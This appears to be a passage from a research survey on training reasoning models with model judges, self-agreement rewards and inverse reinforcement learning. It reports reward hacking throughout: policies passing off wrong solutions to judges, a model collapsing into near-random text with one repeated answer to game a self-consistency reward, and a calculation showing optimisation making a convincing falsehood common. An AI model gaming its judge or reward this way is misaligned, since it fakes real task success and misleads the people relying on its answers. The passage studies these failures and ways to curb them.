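Replacing human judges with a model removes fatigue and time limits, but the policy being trained still has an incentive to exploit the judge's mistakes. Researchers often test this on school mathematics, where an answer key shows what the judge has missed. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that policies easily exploited model judges that had no special training for the task. The answers that fooled the judges were ordinary wrong solutions, which a reader would have to work through the problem to notice, unlike gibberish.

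Even giving the judge the right answer may not be enough. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter judge had the correct answer to each problem and scored solutions from 1 to 5. The policy's scores rose sharply, but its accuracy on new problems peaked early. A KL penalty prevented the worst of this, as did a method that discourages large training gradients. A weaker judge with that method matched a stronger judge without it. The KL penalty was more useful here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

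Training can also pass a judge's doubts on to the model. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes trained models that refused to give correct answers they were able to give, because the judge had doubted that kind of answer. Using several judges did not help when they all had the same doubt. Rewarding a model for agreeing with its other answers worked as well as rewarding it for matching an answer key, and did not transfer the judge's doubts.

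Self-agreement can fail too if training continues too long. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. On two of three training sets, the model's best performance was about as good as that of a model trained on the true answers. On the third, it improved for about 400 to 600 steps and then got much worse. It had learned to write nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem, which guarantees perfect agreement.

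Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training. Such a set is easy to build in mathematics, but in a field where nobody can check the answers, a developer might have to pay experts to build one, or might not notice the collapse until much later.

### Can demonstrations take the place of a verifier?

Experts have often written good answers to questions that no program can check. Copying these answers with SFT has a drawback for models that reason before they reply, because the expert's text usually gives the conclusion without the thinking behind it. In principle, training could maximise the total probability of reaching the expert's answer across all lines of reasoning, but there are far too many to add up.

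Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use inverse reinforcement learning instead. Their method, RARO, is a contest between a policy that reasons and then answers, and a critic that tries to pick out the expert's answer from a pair. As in maximum-entropy IRL, training raises the reward of expert answers and lowers that of the policy's own. One language model plays both roles:

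1. The policy answers a question for which an expert answer exists.
2. The critic sees both answers without knowing which is which, reasons about them, and picks one or declares a tie.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the critic for finding the expert's answer and the policy for being mistaken for the expert.
4. The critic also practises on earlier answers from a store, so that it does not forget how to spot old mistakes.

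Allowing ties keeps the contest stable. The table shows the rewards with the settings that worked best in one set of tests.

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's answer is better | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| The policy's answer is better | 0 | 1 |

A critic that guesses earns 0.5 on average, so it does better by declaring a tie unless it is more than 55% sure. Without the option to declare a tie, the critic would have to guess once the policy matched the expert, and the policy's reward would become random.

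Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Qwen models. The tasks were combining four numbers to make 24, solving problems from a broad mathematics collection called DeepMath, and writing poems, which GPT-5 judged.

| Training | Making 24, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model | Poems that beat the expert's, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT on expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
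| Repeated DPO, expert answers preferred | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

RARO did nearly as well as training with a verifier on the number game and achieved about 60% of the verifier's gain on DeepMath. The RARO models also learned to try combinations, identify mistakes and backtrack, unlike the SFT model. RARO depended on the critic's reasoning. Without it, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.9%, almost exactly the score of SFT.

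The SFT baseline had only answers to copy, so these results do not show that RARO beats SFT trained on good reasoning traces. In mathematics, an expert's answer is also almost an answer key. If the expert's and the policy's answers differ, at least one is wrong, so the critic's task is easier than if it saw only the policy's answer. Poetry is a better test of whether demonstrations can replace a verifier. The gain there was large, but it depends on GPT-5's judgments, and experts' poems still won most comparisons.

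In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) used demonstrations that included reasoning. They trained a critic to score the reasoning and used its scores to train the policy. The table shows accuracy for the version that scored only the end of each solution.

| Task and model | SFT | Learned reward | True verifier |
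|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen 7B | 70.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GSM8K, Llama 8B | 66.6% | 80.6% | 83.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen 7B | 48.1% | 48.5% | 53.5% |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama 8B | 47.2% | 43.3% | 48.4% |
| Medical questions, Qwen 7B | 65.4% | 67.1% | 69.2% |
| Medical questions, Llama 8B | 79.5% | 77.6% | 82.8% |

The learned reward did much better than SFT on school mathematics, but about the same or slightly worse elsewhere. The two-point loss on medical questions is about the size of the margin of error. A third model, with 4 billion parameters, improved on all three tasks.

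The method also needs little judgement from the critic, because Fanconi and colleagues counted a policy's solution as a good example if its final answer matched the expert's and as a bad example otherwise. A smaller Qwen model scored 56% on GSM8K with this rule and 31% without it. Without the rule, the critic learned to tell the expert's writing from the model's, a problem Sun and van der Schaar avoided by comparing two versions of the same model. Matching final answers works for numbers and multiple-choice questions, but it is hard to apply to research reports, because two good reports may not share a single line.

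The learned reward had other uses. When it picked the best of 16 solutions, accuracy improved in 26 of 27 tests. It could also find mistakes that the researchers had planted in correct solutions. For the Llama model, the sharpest fall in reward came within seven tokens of the mistake in up to 86% of cases, compared with about 56% by chance. A sharp fall in reward could therefore show a person where to look first when checking a long argument.

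### Is it safer to copy people or to optimise their judgements?

The safety argument for imitation applies the inequality from the section on copying to any harm $h$ between 0 and 1, even one that nobody has thought to measure:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[h] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[h] + D_H(\hat\pi,\pi_E).$$

If a careful doctor gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 answers and the distance between the doctor and the copy is 0.01, the copy gives dangerous advice in at most 1.1% of its answers. Imperfect copying accounts for 1 percentage point of that limit, so a less accurate copy would offer less protection.

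Optimising a judgement has no such limit, so a mistake too rare to notice in the starting model can become normal behaviour. Suppose the starting model writes a certain kind of convincing falsehood once in 1,000 answers, and the judge scores it 1 point higher than the honest alternatives. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under the RLHF objective writes the falsehood about 96% of the time.

But the same calculation applies to a brilliant answer that the model finds once in 1,000 attempts and the judge recognises. Optimisation can make that answer common too, which is how Hopper learned a backflip that nobody could demonstrate. Imitation would leave it as rare as it is among the demonstrators. People who favour imitation expect the judge's highest scores to go to convincing mistakes, at least on hard questions, while people who favour optimisation expect them to go mostly to better answers.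 The sycophancy measurements support both expectations, since the reward models scored the truthful answer higher on most prompts but scored the answer that repeated the user's error higher on a large minority.

Imitation also depends on choosing trustworthy demonstrators. If nobody can tell good medical advice from bad, nobody can tell which doctor to copy. One advantage of demonstrations is that an expert can spend a week on one report, whereas a labeller may have minutes for each of thousands of comparisons. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people working without a time limit provided the correct answers to the reading questions. Experts could take just as long to judge answers, but their comparisons would then cost as much as demonstrations.

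The demonstrators are often other models. OpenAI fine-tunes its models on ideal responses from humans or existing models, and StepFun has its specialist models write examples for the final one. If preference training made those demonstrators sycophantic, copying them would make the new model sycophantic too, even if its own training used no reward model. Any limit set relative to such a demonstrator therefore depends on what the demonstrator's own judges rewarded.

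RARO and similar methods fall between the two approaches. They aim to match the experts, but they train the policy by rewarding answers that a critic mistakes for expert ones. Retraining the critic throughout makes it harder for the policy to keep exploiting any one weakness. Even so, in some of Fanconi and colleagues' runs, the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not, especially when the critic scored every token. The researchers could see this because their questions had answer keys.
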